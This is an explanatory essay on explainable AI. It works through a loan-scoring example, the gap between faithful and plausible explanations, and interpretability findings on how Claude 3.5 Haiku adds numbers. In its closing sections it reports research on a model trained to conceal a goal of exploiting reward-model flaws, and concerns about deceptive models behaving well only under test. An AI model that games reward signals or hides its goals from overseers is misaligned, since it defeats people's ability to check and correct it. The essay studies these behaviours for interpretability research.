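# Three aims of explaining AI systems: understanding, prediction by analogy and believability

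## What people ask for when they ask for an explanation of an AI system

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to give people usable accounts of why AI systems produce their outputs. Engineers want these accounts so they can find faults, and people whose loans or medical treatment depend on a system want to learn what happened in their case. Someone who asks for an "explanation" may want to understand how the system works, to predict what it will do by comparing it with something more familiar, or to have an account they can accept without being able to check it. An explanation can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others.

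### One refusal and three replies

Suppose a lender uses a simple scoring system to decide on loans. The score is the applicant's income in thousands minus 10 for each late payment, but late payments don't count for customers of more than five years. The system approves only scores of 40 or more. Ana has an income of 45 thousand and one late payment, and she has been a customer for two years. Her score is 45 − 10 = 35, so the system refuses her the loan, and she asks the lender why.

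The lender could give Ana the full rule, and she could then redo the sum herself. If the late payment was the bank's mistake, her score should have been 45 and she should have got the loan. An income of 50 thousand would have been enough even with the late payment, and once she has been a customer for more than five years, the late payment will stop counting. She can also work out that the system refuses anyone on 39 thousand, however good their payment record, and approves a six-year customer on 42 thousand with four late payments. Ana may well find that unfair, and she can now say exactly what she objects to.

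Or the lender could tell her that the system "acts like a cautious loan officer". Ana has some idea of how cautious loan officers behave, so she can make decent guesses, such as that the system will reject someone with a low income and missed payments and approve someone with a high income and a clean record. But she can't tell from the comparison where it stops holding. She would probably guess wrong about the six-year customer with four late payments, whom a cautious officer would likely turn away. She might also spend an afternoon collecting proof of her savings, which a human officer would consider but the score doesn't include.

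The last reply is "your credit history was insufficient". Ana may accept it, because it sounds official and has some connection with the truth, since a late payment did cost her the loan. But "insufficient" could mean too short, too thin or too blemished. If she assumes it means too short and takes out a credit card to build a longer record, her score stays at 35. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that explanations meant to let people contest a decision need to contain falsifiable claims and offer a way to challenge them. This reply contains no claim definite enough for Ana to dispute.

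Part of the difficulty is the word "why". Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on explanation from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, often leaving the other thing unsaid. Ana might mean "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", and then her income, her late payment and her two years as a customer are all relevant. If she means "why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour, who earns the same?", the answer may be the late payment alone. According to *GFGE* (2026), a framework for sorting explanation methods, people may want a reason or a contrast, but they may also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, what they could realistically change, or how the system behaves overall. The full rule contains the information needed to answer all of these questions,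 but Ana still has to pick out the part she needs. That is easy with three inputs, but for most AI systems Miller thinks it unreasonable to expect a layperson to understand a complete chain of causes, however well it is presented.

### The three aims and their tests

*Understanding* an AI system means grasping how it produces its behaviour well enough to say what would change if its parts or inputs were different. Understanding in this sense is an ability, not a feeling of clarity, and what-if questions can test it. Someone who understands the lender's system could say what Ana's score would be with two late payments (a change to the inputs), or whom the lender would start refusing if it dropped the five-year exemption (a change to the parts).

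*Prediction by analogy* means predicting what a system will do by reasoning from a similar, better-known system. The better-known system is the source (here the loan officer), and the system being predicted is the target. The test is whether the person correctly predicts new cases, regardless of how good their reasoning was. The source can also be a surrogate model, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex one.

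*Believability* is the quality of an explanation that leads a person to accept it without understanding what it rests on. Unlike the other two aims, it can be tested without looking at the system. An examiner must know what the system does to mark Ana's answers to what-if questions or her forecasts, but can find out from Ana alone whether she accepts the lender's reply. People accept many things they cannot check, sometimes with good reason, so there is nothing inherently wrong with aiming for believability. But a person's acceptance of an explanation is not evidence about the system unless something else links the two.

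Researchers already use procedures close to the first two tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two. In forward simulation, people study explained examples and then predict the model's output on other inputs. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output when the experimenter alters that input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to explanations from language models. Both procedures measure simulatability, which is how well a person can work out a system's output for a given input. Neither covers changes to the system's parts, so they test only some of what understanding requires.

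The threefold division has no single standard source, though its parts are familiar. Miller takes learning to be the main function of explanation, cites the psychologist Fritz Heider for the view that people want a stable model they can use for prediction and control, and counts persuasion among the other functions. He also points out that the person asking may want to understand a decision while the explainer wants to win trust, in which case a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve the explainer better. The lender's third reply could have come about this way. The philosophy of science also supports the wider idea that no one type of explanation suits every purpose. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews this work and concludes that different types may be best for different explanatory goals.

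### Why people call neural networks black boxes

Much of what people now call AI contains no short written rule like the lender's. A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. It then passes the results to another layer, which does the same with its own weights. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training procedure starts with more or less arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. A lender that trained a network on its past loans might have millions of weights. An engineer could look at every weight without finding a rule such as "ignore late payments after five years", even if the network behaved exactly that way.

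In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" for either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that its owner keeps secret. The lender's simple rule would be a black box in the second sense if the lender refused to publish it. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* identifies another obstacle, technical illiteracy, which would affect an applicant who had the formula but could not read it. Publication deals with secrecy and teaching deals with illiteracy, but neither does much to make a function with a million weights comprehensible.

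The latest International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, finds that even developers often have difficulty predicting how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every company at the leading edge of AI development now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing.

An opaque system does not always need an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) gives the examples of postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, and says a system can do without one if its errors have no significant consequences or if long study and use have given people grounds to trust its results. The paper argues that the need arises when designers have not written down everything they care about. Lipton makes a similar point with a model for predicting death from pneumonia, which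 gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Measuring accuracy on past records could not have revealed this problem, so someone had to ask what the prediction was based on.

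### One output or the whole system

Ana asked about her own refusal, but a regulator might ask how the lender decides in general. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls the first question local, covering one input and small deviations from it, and the second global, covering the entire model and all its decision paths. "Your late payment took 10 points off your score, and without it you would have passed" is a good local explanation. It holds for Ana and people much like her, but it leaves out the five-year exemption, so it would mislead a customer of six years who relied on it.

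The lender's rule has a short global explanation that yields every local one. For large networks, local explanations are usually easier to give than global ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a standard model of epidemics as an example of a global explanation, since its few equations can be used to simulate what would happen if the rates in them changed. It says such explanations are often impossible for complex black-box models, whereas local explanations ("Why did my loan get rejected?") are feasible in somewhat sound ways. Local explanations are narrow, however. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

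### Post-hoc, faithful and plausible

Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, which means they account for a system's output after the fact, using a method separate from the process that produced the output. A letter whose wording a clerk chooses afterwards from a list of standard reasons is also post-hoc, but the full rule is not, because it produced Ana's refusal.

An explanation produced separately from a decision can misdescribe how the decision was made. An explanation is faithful if it correctly represents the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on keeping the two properties separate because each can occur without the other. The full rule is faithful, but Ana may find it hard to believe that a lender would approve someone with four late payments and refuse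 her for one. "Your credit history was insufficient" is plausible but only loosely faithful. Lipton describes researchers who trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to put the strategy into words. They trained the second model on human players' explanations, so its sentences might well sound right without describing how the first model chose.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Their judgements measure plausibility instead. Testing whether users make better decisions with the explanation than without it does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon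 learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Researchers therefore use indirect tests. One, erasure, removes what the explanation singled out and checks whether the output changes. Removing Ana's late payment raises her score from 35 to 45, which supports the claim that the payment mattered. For a six-year customer with the same income and one late payment, removing the payment changes nothing, while removing the six years turns an approval into a refusal, so how much one entry matters depends on the other. Methods that give each part of the input its own importance assume that the parts contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Other tests rely on other assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*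 (2026) notes that the tests' results can vary across tasks and models, and describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that any explanation loses information, but conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, so that a method can be faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. Their conclusion seems more useful. An explanation for a busy person has to leave things out, which is a different fault from getting them wrong. For example, "The late payment took off 10 points" omits most of the lender's rule but correctly represents what happened to Ana's score.

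Plausibility is close to believability, but it also covers an engineer who may be convinced by an explanation after checking it line by line, whereas believability concerns people who accept an explanation without understanding its basis. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, defines plausibility as fit with human expectations and mentions better acceptance as a reason for wanting it. By contrast, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and its pursuit as an ethical issue. Ana's lender has such an incentive, since it benefits from any letter that ends the correspondence.

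### Where published divisions fit and where they do not

Lipton sorts the field into transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc interpretability ("what else can the model tell me?"). Transparency comes in three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. The lender's rule is simulatable and decomposable, but algorithmic transparency does not apply because nobody trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies its models by these three forms.

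Transparency clearly belongs with understanding. Post-hoc interpretability does not match any single aim, because Lipton classifies explanations by source, while the three aims classify them by purpose. A post-hoc explanation may help someone predict what a system will do, or may only reassure them. One of Lipton's post-hoc types, explanation by example, resembles prediction by analogy, as when a system supports its diagnosis of a tumour by showing similar tumours. But prediction by analogy compares systems rather than individual cases. Lipton says that his division is not absolute.

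Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by how one should judge them, an approach closer to the three aims. His two axes, from particular to general and from mechanistic to social, give four types. Bryson, in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, starts from what a vendor or regulator could ask for. The table applies both lists to Ana's refusal.

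| Published type | What it would be in Ana's case | Nearest aim |
|---|---|---|
| Yao: Diagnostic (mechanistic, particular) | The late payment took 10 points off her score | Understanding, for one output |
| Yao: Expectation (mechanistic, general) | Nobody on less than 40 thousand ever gets a loan | Prediction, though without an analogy |
| Yao: Explication (social, particular) | The same facts in words that Ana can follow | Understanding or believability, depending on the test |
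| Yao: Role (social, general) | Why a score should decide on loans at all, and who reviews it | None |
| Bryson: human actions | Who set the threshold at 40 and put the system into use | None |
| Bryson: probing inputs | Her application again, with an income of 50 thousand | Understanding, for changes of input |
| Bryson: logs | The stored record of her data and her score | Evidence for any of the three |
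| Bryson: readable representation | The full rule | Understanding |
| Bryson: simpler fitted model | A rule of thumb that imitates past decisions | Prediction |
| Bryson: "deep explanation" | The role of every weight, if the lender used a network | None, since she calls it useless |

The Role and human-actions rows have no matching aim because they concern people and institutions. Yao compares the Role type to asking whether the person who wrote a prescription is a doctor, which establishes whether they were entitled to prescribe but not whether this prescription was right. Ana could want that sort of answer very much, but even a full understanding of the score would not provide it.

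The Explication row has another problem. Yao allows that one can judge whether an explanation is true separately from whether it produces understanding in the listener. If the only evidence of understanding is that the listener feels enlightened, a false account could do just as well, and the test becomes one of believability. He therefore wants Explication to rest on accurate Diagnostic explanations. But his examples of Diagnostic methods include saliency maps, to which Rudin strongly objects. She shows two maps for a picture of a husky, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Such a map shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

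Bryson dismisses deep explanation by pointing out that someone who audits a bank asks for its accounts, not for a map of its employees' synapses. This is persuasive for auditors but less so for a developer looking for a fault inside a network, and she accepts that developers who understand their system's components are better placed to debug it. Probing inputs is the more troublesome item on her list. Ana could resubmit her application a hundred times with different figures, note each decision, and become very good at answering what-if questions about applicants without ever seeing the rule. But unless she had reconstructed the rule from her notes, she still could not work out what would happen if the lender changed it.

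## Understanding how a system works

If Ana could forecast the lender's decisions from repeated trials alone, she would still lack an understanding of how the system works. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* brings together three philosophers' accounts of understanding. Linda Zagzebski describes it as grasping how parts relate to other parts and perhaps to the whole. Stephen Grimm holds that what we understand is a structure whose elements depend on one another, and John Greco calls understanding knowledge of a system of dependence relations. All three accounts require more than knowing that something is so. Ana knows that the system refused her as soon as she opens the letter, but she understands the refusal only when she grasps what it depended on.

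Knowing the cause may not be enough either. Páez imagines someone who has often heard on the news that greenhouse gases are largely responsible for global warming, but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming, but could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Páez would therefore say that they do not understand why it is warming. A letter truthfully telling Ana that she was refused the loan because of her late payment would leave her in much the same position. She would know the cause, but not whether a higher income could have made up for the late payment.

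### One decision and the whole model

Epistemologists call the grasp of a single event "understanding-why" and the grasp of a whole system "objectual understanding". Páez follows Grimm in treating understanding-why as a local form of objectual understanding, because answering what-if questions about an event takes knowledge of the system it belongs to. Someone who knows nothing about the atmosphere can't work out what a volcano would do to it. For AI, this means that understanding a decision requires understanding at least some of the model that made it. How much depends on the questions a person wants to answer. Ana can understand her refusal from the subtraction and the threshold, but she would need to know more about the model to work out what would have happened if she had been a customer for six years.

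Páez also denies that changing the inputs and watching the decisions is genuine counterfactual reasoning, because it yields only generalisations from the cases someone tried. If Ana never entered more than five years as a customer, her notes would contain no sign of the exemption. But elsewhere in the paper he counts adjusting a lever and observing the effects as a way of beginning to understand a system, which seems a fairer description of what Ana is doing. She might work out the rule from her trials, and could then reason from it and test it on a case she had not yet tried.

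Psychologists also distinguish between functional and mechanistic understanding. An alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her at seven (functional) and because a circuit has closed between the buzzer and the power source (mechanistic). People find functional reasoning easier and often prefer it. Páez thinks that relying on functional understanding alone with AI means trusting the system like an oracle, which is risky because a model that did well on past data may have picked up patterns that will not hold in future. He accepts that the risk hardly matters for film recommendations.

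Understanding is also connected with truth, though philosophers disagree about how closely. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who believes that vandals burned down their house when the cause was faulty wiring. This person does not understand why the house burned down, even if their explanation is coherent. Páez replies with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to work out why a bridge collapsed. It would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. But Newton's theory is very nearly right about the forces on a bridge, while the homeowner is wrong about what started the fire. A simplified model of an AI system could resemble either case.

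### Six abilities

Researchers still need a way to find out whether a particular person understands a particular system. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose describing understanding in terms of people's abilities, partly because experimenters can measure them. They group these abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants, one of whom is called April.

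| Ability | What the person can do | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what an output or other piece of information means | The hiring manager sees that the system has ranked April tenth |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate | April judges whether a protected attribute influenced her rejection |
| Predicting | Anticipate roughly what the system will do with a given input | A consultant expects a good ranking for April and encourages her to apply |
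| Intervening | Find the change that will produce a chosen result | April adds information that she knows to be influential, or a developer alters the model to make it fairer |
| Explaining | Give the causes of an output, or describe the parts and how they interact | Someone sets out the branches of the decision tree behind the ranking |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a whole system and how they work together to meet set requirements | A developer builds a ranking system that is both accurate and fair |

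The abilities tend to become more demanding further down the table, except that Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. The order is not strict, since a programmer might be able to explain exactly how the system produced a ranking but know too little about the job to assess whether the ranking was sensible. Training a neural network does not count as designing it, because the people who train it don't specify how it will work.

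Only some of these abilities are good evidence that a person understands how a system produces its behaviour. The hiring manager can recognise that April came tenth, and act on it, while knowing nothing else about the system. Speith and colleagues note that people can learn to predict a system's outputs by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing what happens in between. Intervening usually takes more understanding, because the person has to reason backwards from a result to the change that would produce it. To change the model's inner workings, they also have to know what its parts do.

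It is less clear whether understanding consists of these abilities or whether they are only a sign of it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose objection Speith and colleagues discuss, thinks such abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than interpretability itself. An engineer who could no longer speak or type would lose the ability to explain or alter the system, but presumably she would still understand it. People can also seem to have these abilities without understanding the system. A student can recite an explanation word for word without following it, and someone may guess a system's output correctly several times in a row if there are only two possible outputs.

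Speith and colleagues reply that reciting is not explaining and that lucky guessing is not predicting. They say experimenters can catch both by asking people to rephrase the explanation or to make predictions about a range of altered cases. This is sound practical advice. But if reciting doesn't count as explaining because the student has not grasped anything, then grasping is already part of what "explaining" means, and the ability to explain cannot be used to define grasping. It seems better to treat abilities as evidence of understanding. Speith and colleagues come close to this when they concede that abilities would be "fallible proxies" on a more demanding philosophical account.

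A person's abilities are better evidence of understanding than their own opinion, even if that evidence is fallible. Speith and colleagues cite experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to explain everyday objects and found that they had consistently overrated their understanding.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

The parts of the lender's system are easy to name because someone wrote them down, but researchers have to find the parts of a neural network. *Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to identify the computations inside a trained neural network. In this field, a mechanism is a set of internal components and the causal links through which they turn an input into an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic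 released in October 2024.

A single neuron in the model usually responds to several unrelated things, so instead of analysing neurons, the researchers trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the original using 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output. They then dropped the weak links and grouped features that played similar roles. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by suppressing or replacing features in that model and checking whether its behaviour changed as the diagram implied.

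One such test used the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The diagram suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This change would not be expected if the model had only memorised the sentence. But the diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

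When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the sum. Features that respond to numbers of about the right magnitude activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path deals only with the last digit. Because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table activates features for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough to determine the answer alone, but 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5, and the model outputs 95.

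In related experiments on the same sum, the researchers suppressed features in each path. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path became inactive, the features for a sum near 92 mostly stayed active, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warned against reading too much into the exact figures. When they suppressed the rough-size features instead, the last-digit path was unaffected.

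The addition-table feature was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one case, the model had to supply the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who knew about this feature could have predicted the change, even though the reference does not mention addition.

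The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the diagram for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to describe addition in different ways. Its descriptions imitate explanations in its training text, most of which people wrote about their own methods.

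The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 also gives a 1 to carry and the school method would produce the same answer. Better evidence against carrying is that the features for a sum near 92 stayed active when the last-digit path was suppressed, whereas anyone who carries has to add the ones before they can settle the tens. The school method and the parallel paths can therefore give the same output for every sum but respond differently when someone interferes with their parts. Only an explanation based on the parallel paths would help an engineer work out where to look if the model started getting last digits wrong.

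The addition case also weakens one of Páez's arguments. He wrote that nobody can trace a deep neural network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers, partly because building such models involves randomness. But a network's weights are fixed once training ends, and researchers can follow a single calculation through them, as they did here. Páez may still be right about most of what large models do.

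Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, and the diagrams fill the gaps with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes attention patterns as given. Attention moves information from one place in the text to another, so a diagram can show what information moved without showing why. In one of their examples, where the model had to give the opposite of "small", a crucial step seemed to happen in attention.

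### What makes a good account of a mechanism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions for an explanation of this kind. It must be model-level, which means it concerns the neural network and not the software around it. If a chatbot passed 36 + 59 to a calculator, the features inside its network would not explain the answer. It must also be ontic, which means the things it mentions really exist in the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, leading step by step from input to output without gaps. Finally, it must be falsifiable, so that evidence could show it to be wrong.

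The third condition excludes many statements that people ordinarily accept as explanations. For example, someone might say that the model answers 95 because its job is to give correct sums, or because models of its size nearly always get such sums right. The first explanation gives a purpose and the second a statistical regularity, but neither describes anything that happens between the question and the answer.

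Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define faithfulness precisely. Suppose an explanation implies an intermediate state sᵢ at each layer i of the network, where the actual activations are xᵢ. The explanation is "explanatorily faithful" over a set of inputs to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer. "Behavioural faithfulness" is weaker and requires only that the final outputs agree. The school method of addition is behaviourally faithful to Claude 3.5 Haiku wherever the model adds correctly, but it is not explanatorily faithful because, as far as anyone has found, no layer contains a carried 1.

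Judged strictly by the four conditions, the account of addition by parallel paths, one of the field's best-known results, is a partial explanation. It is clearly model-level, and the suppression experiments could have refuted it. Whether it is ontic is harder to say, because the features belong to the replacement model. The interventions suggest that something in the original model performs the same function, but not that the original divides the computation in the same way. The error nodes and the unexplained attention patterns also leave gaps in the causal chain.

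Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized language models and found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which treats addition as rotation. On a dial with ten marks, moving 9 marks forward from 6 passes the top and stops at 5, the last digit of 15. On a dial with a hundred marks, moving 59 marks forward from 36 stops at 95. This account need not conflict with the parallel paths, since a ten-mark dial gives the last digit, much as the last-digit path does, and the two accounts concern different models.

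Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on who is asking, so a system can have more than one good description. A person can only use an explanation built from concepts they understand, and how precise it must be depends on what they want to do with it. A rough account may be enough to steer a model away from a bad habit, while guaranteeing that it will never do something takes a very detailed one. This leaves much to the judgement of the person asking, but it does not make every account acceptable, since the explanation about carrying the 1 is wrong at any level of precision.

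### What a model can put into words

Although the model misdescribed its own addition, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, presents evidence that a model can report some of its internal processing correctly. The study borrows from a theory of the human brain. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, people can describe some of their brain activity, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning, but most of what the brain does, such as adjusting posture, happens without their noticing. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division inside Claude.

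The Jacobian lens is a technique that identifies the internal representations a model is poised to put into words at a given moment. Together, these representations are called the J-space. According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the J-space lies within a band of the network's intermediate layers. The model can report what is in the J-space, bring something into it on request, and use it for intermediate reasoning steps that it does not write out. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent.

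To see how much this mattered, the researchers stopped the model from using its J-space. It still conversed normally but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent speech and correct grammar apparently do not depend on the J-space.

Blocking a component shows which abilities depend on it, just as disconnecting a fuel pump shows that a car needs one. Unlike the addition diagram, it does not show how the component works, but the finding covers a much wider range of behaviour than a single sum. The finding also does not support the model's explanation that it carried the 1. A model might correctly report that it is representing "France" and still give a false account of how it got from there to "Paris".

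The commentary by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache is not entirely an outside check, because their own theory inspired much of the study. They also say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the company was still revising its report, and that some of the revisions responded to this exchange. That probably improved the report, but a replication by people with no stake in the theory would be stronger evidence.

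### How much understanding to aim for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability research should aim for something like a brain scan for AI that could reveal most of a model's serious problems, including any tendency to deceive people. He wanted this to be possible by 2027, before models become overwhelmingly powerful. He worried that a deceptive model might behave well whenever anyone tested it, so only examining its internals would expose it.

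Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had worked on taking networks apart in detail, but later that year it stopped treating complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now recommends starting from a specific safety problem, choosing a task on which researchers can measure progress, and trying the simplest method first, even if that means just reading what the model writes. Disappointing results had led to this change. In one comparison, a popular technique for extracting features did worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler classifier.

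Anthropic's own results partly support each side. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was a supposed preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey's team found a feature representing these flaws, and it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When the same questions appeared without the conversation format, it was active in only one. Suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. Even with a very incomplete picture of the network, the team could expose a goal that the model had been trained to conceal, although they knew there was something to find.

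Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one. Partial understanding can therefore reveal a fault, but ruling one out takes nearly complete understanding. Nanda's programme suits the search for faults. Amodei wants much more assurance than that, and a method that gives satisfying insight into a quarter of prompts is far from providing it.

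It is also uncertain whether complete understanding is possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that people can understand the algorithms networks learn the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if it were false. The addition case is some evidence for it. But Lindsey and colleagues report that describing even simple responses faithfully seems to require an overwhelmingly large causal graph, and that their published accounts always leave something out. A true description that no person could understand would do little to help Amodei's plan, unless people were willing to let another machine read it for them.

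Krishnan goes further than Nanda's team. She would stop trying to define understanding and pursue fairness, accountability and similar aims directly. Speith and colleagues answer that those aims share requirements, so a common name for those requirements is useful. For example, April needs to assess whether her rejection was fair, and an auditor needs to assess the whole system and predict whether it will stay fair. Their answer seems right, though it suggests that nobody should demand more understanding than the purpose requires. The lender could correct a wrongly recorded late payment, for instance, without anyone there knowing how the score works.

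### A reader with every weight, and a divided team

Someone can meet the definition of understanding, read literally, and yet may have no more idea of how a large network adds numbers than someone who has never seen it. Suppose they have a complete list of the network's weights, a description of how they connect, and unlimited time and paper. They could calculate the network's output for any input by hand. They could also change a weight and recalculate to see what difference it made. They could therefore say what would change if the inputs or the parts were different, which is all the definition literally requires.

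The reader can't say in advance which weights to alter so that the model answers 98, or notice that the same machinery produces sums and the dates of journal volumes. They have to start the calculation again for each new question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability researchers as being in a similar position, knowing a network's arithmetic perfectly but very little about its algorithm. They connect understanding with compression. On their account, someone who understands a set of observations can put them into a shorter form and use it to reproduce the observations or predict new ones, whereas the reader has only the full calculation.

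The definition should therefore also require that a person who understands a system can answer at least some what-if questions without running it again. Lipton's requirement that someone be able to step through a simulatable model in reasonable time excludes the patient reader for a similar reason. The added requirement makes little difference for a system as small as the lender's, because anyone who can do Ana's sum in their head can also see at a glance that ten thousand more in income would cancel out one late payment.

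Suppose one engineer understands the last-digit path, a second understands the rough-size path, and a third knows how the two combine. Someone asks what the model would answer if the features for a number ending in 6 were suppressed. The first engineer can say that the last digit will be wrong, and the second that the sum will still be in the nineties. The third can say how those results combine, but only after hearing them from the other two. Together they can answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Large projects already divide the work to some extent. The paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku has 27 authors, who split the methods, software and case studies among themselves.

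If we judge understanding by abilities, the team understands how the model adds, but on Zagzebski's description it is doubtful whether anyone does, because no single person grasps how all the parts relate. Abilities seem the better guide here, provided that the members combine their knowledge. Three separate reports would not answer the question, even if all were correct. Each engineer still has to accept the other two's findings without grasping what they rest on, so each has a believable account of two-thirds of the mechanism but does not understand it. If the third engineer leaves, the other two will still understand their own paths, but the team will no longer be able to explain how the model gets from those paths to 95.

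## Predicting a system from a simpler model built to imitate it

The two remaining engineers can no longer explain how the language model gets to 95, but they could predict most of its answers to sums with a pocket calculator. This works because the calculator and the model both usually give the right answer, even though they work in different ways. The engineers could not use the calculator to predict what happens when someone interferes with the model, such as that suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 makes it answer 98.

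### When an analogy is a good guide

The engineers with the calculator are reasoning by analogy. The source and the target share some known features, and the source has a further feature, so the target probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) classes most such arguments as inductive, meaning the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

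Good and bad analogies can have the same form, as two examples in *The Material Theory of Induction* show. Galileo saw shadows on the moon that were shaped and moved like the shadows of mountains on earth, and he correctly concluded that the moon has mountains. The moon also has depressions that look like seas, but it would be wrong to conclude that they contain water.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a finer division in 1966. Suppose Ana doesn't know her lender's rule, so she uses a second bank's published rule as a guide. Both banks ask about income and count late payments, and these shared features make up the positive analogy. The second bank has no branches and Ana's has several, which belongs to the negative analogy, the features on which source and target differ. The second bank also ignores late payments by students, but Ana doesn't know whether hers does. This exemption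 belongs to the neutral analogy, the features that the target may or may not share. Predictions by analogy always concern features in the neutral analogy.

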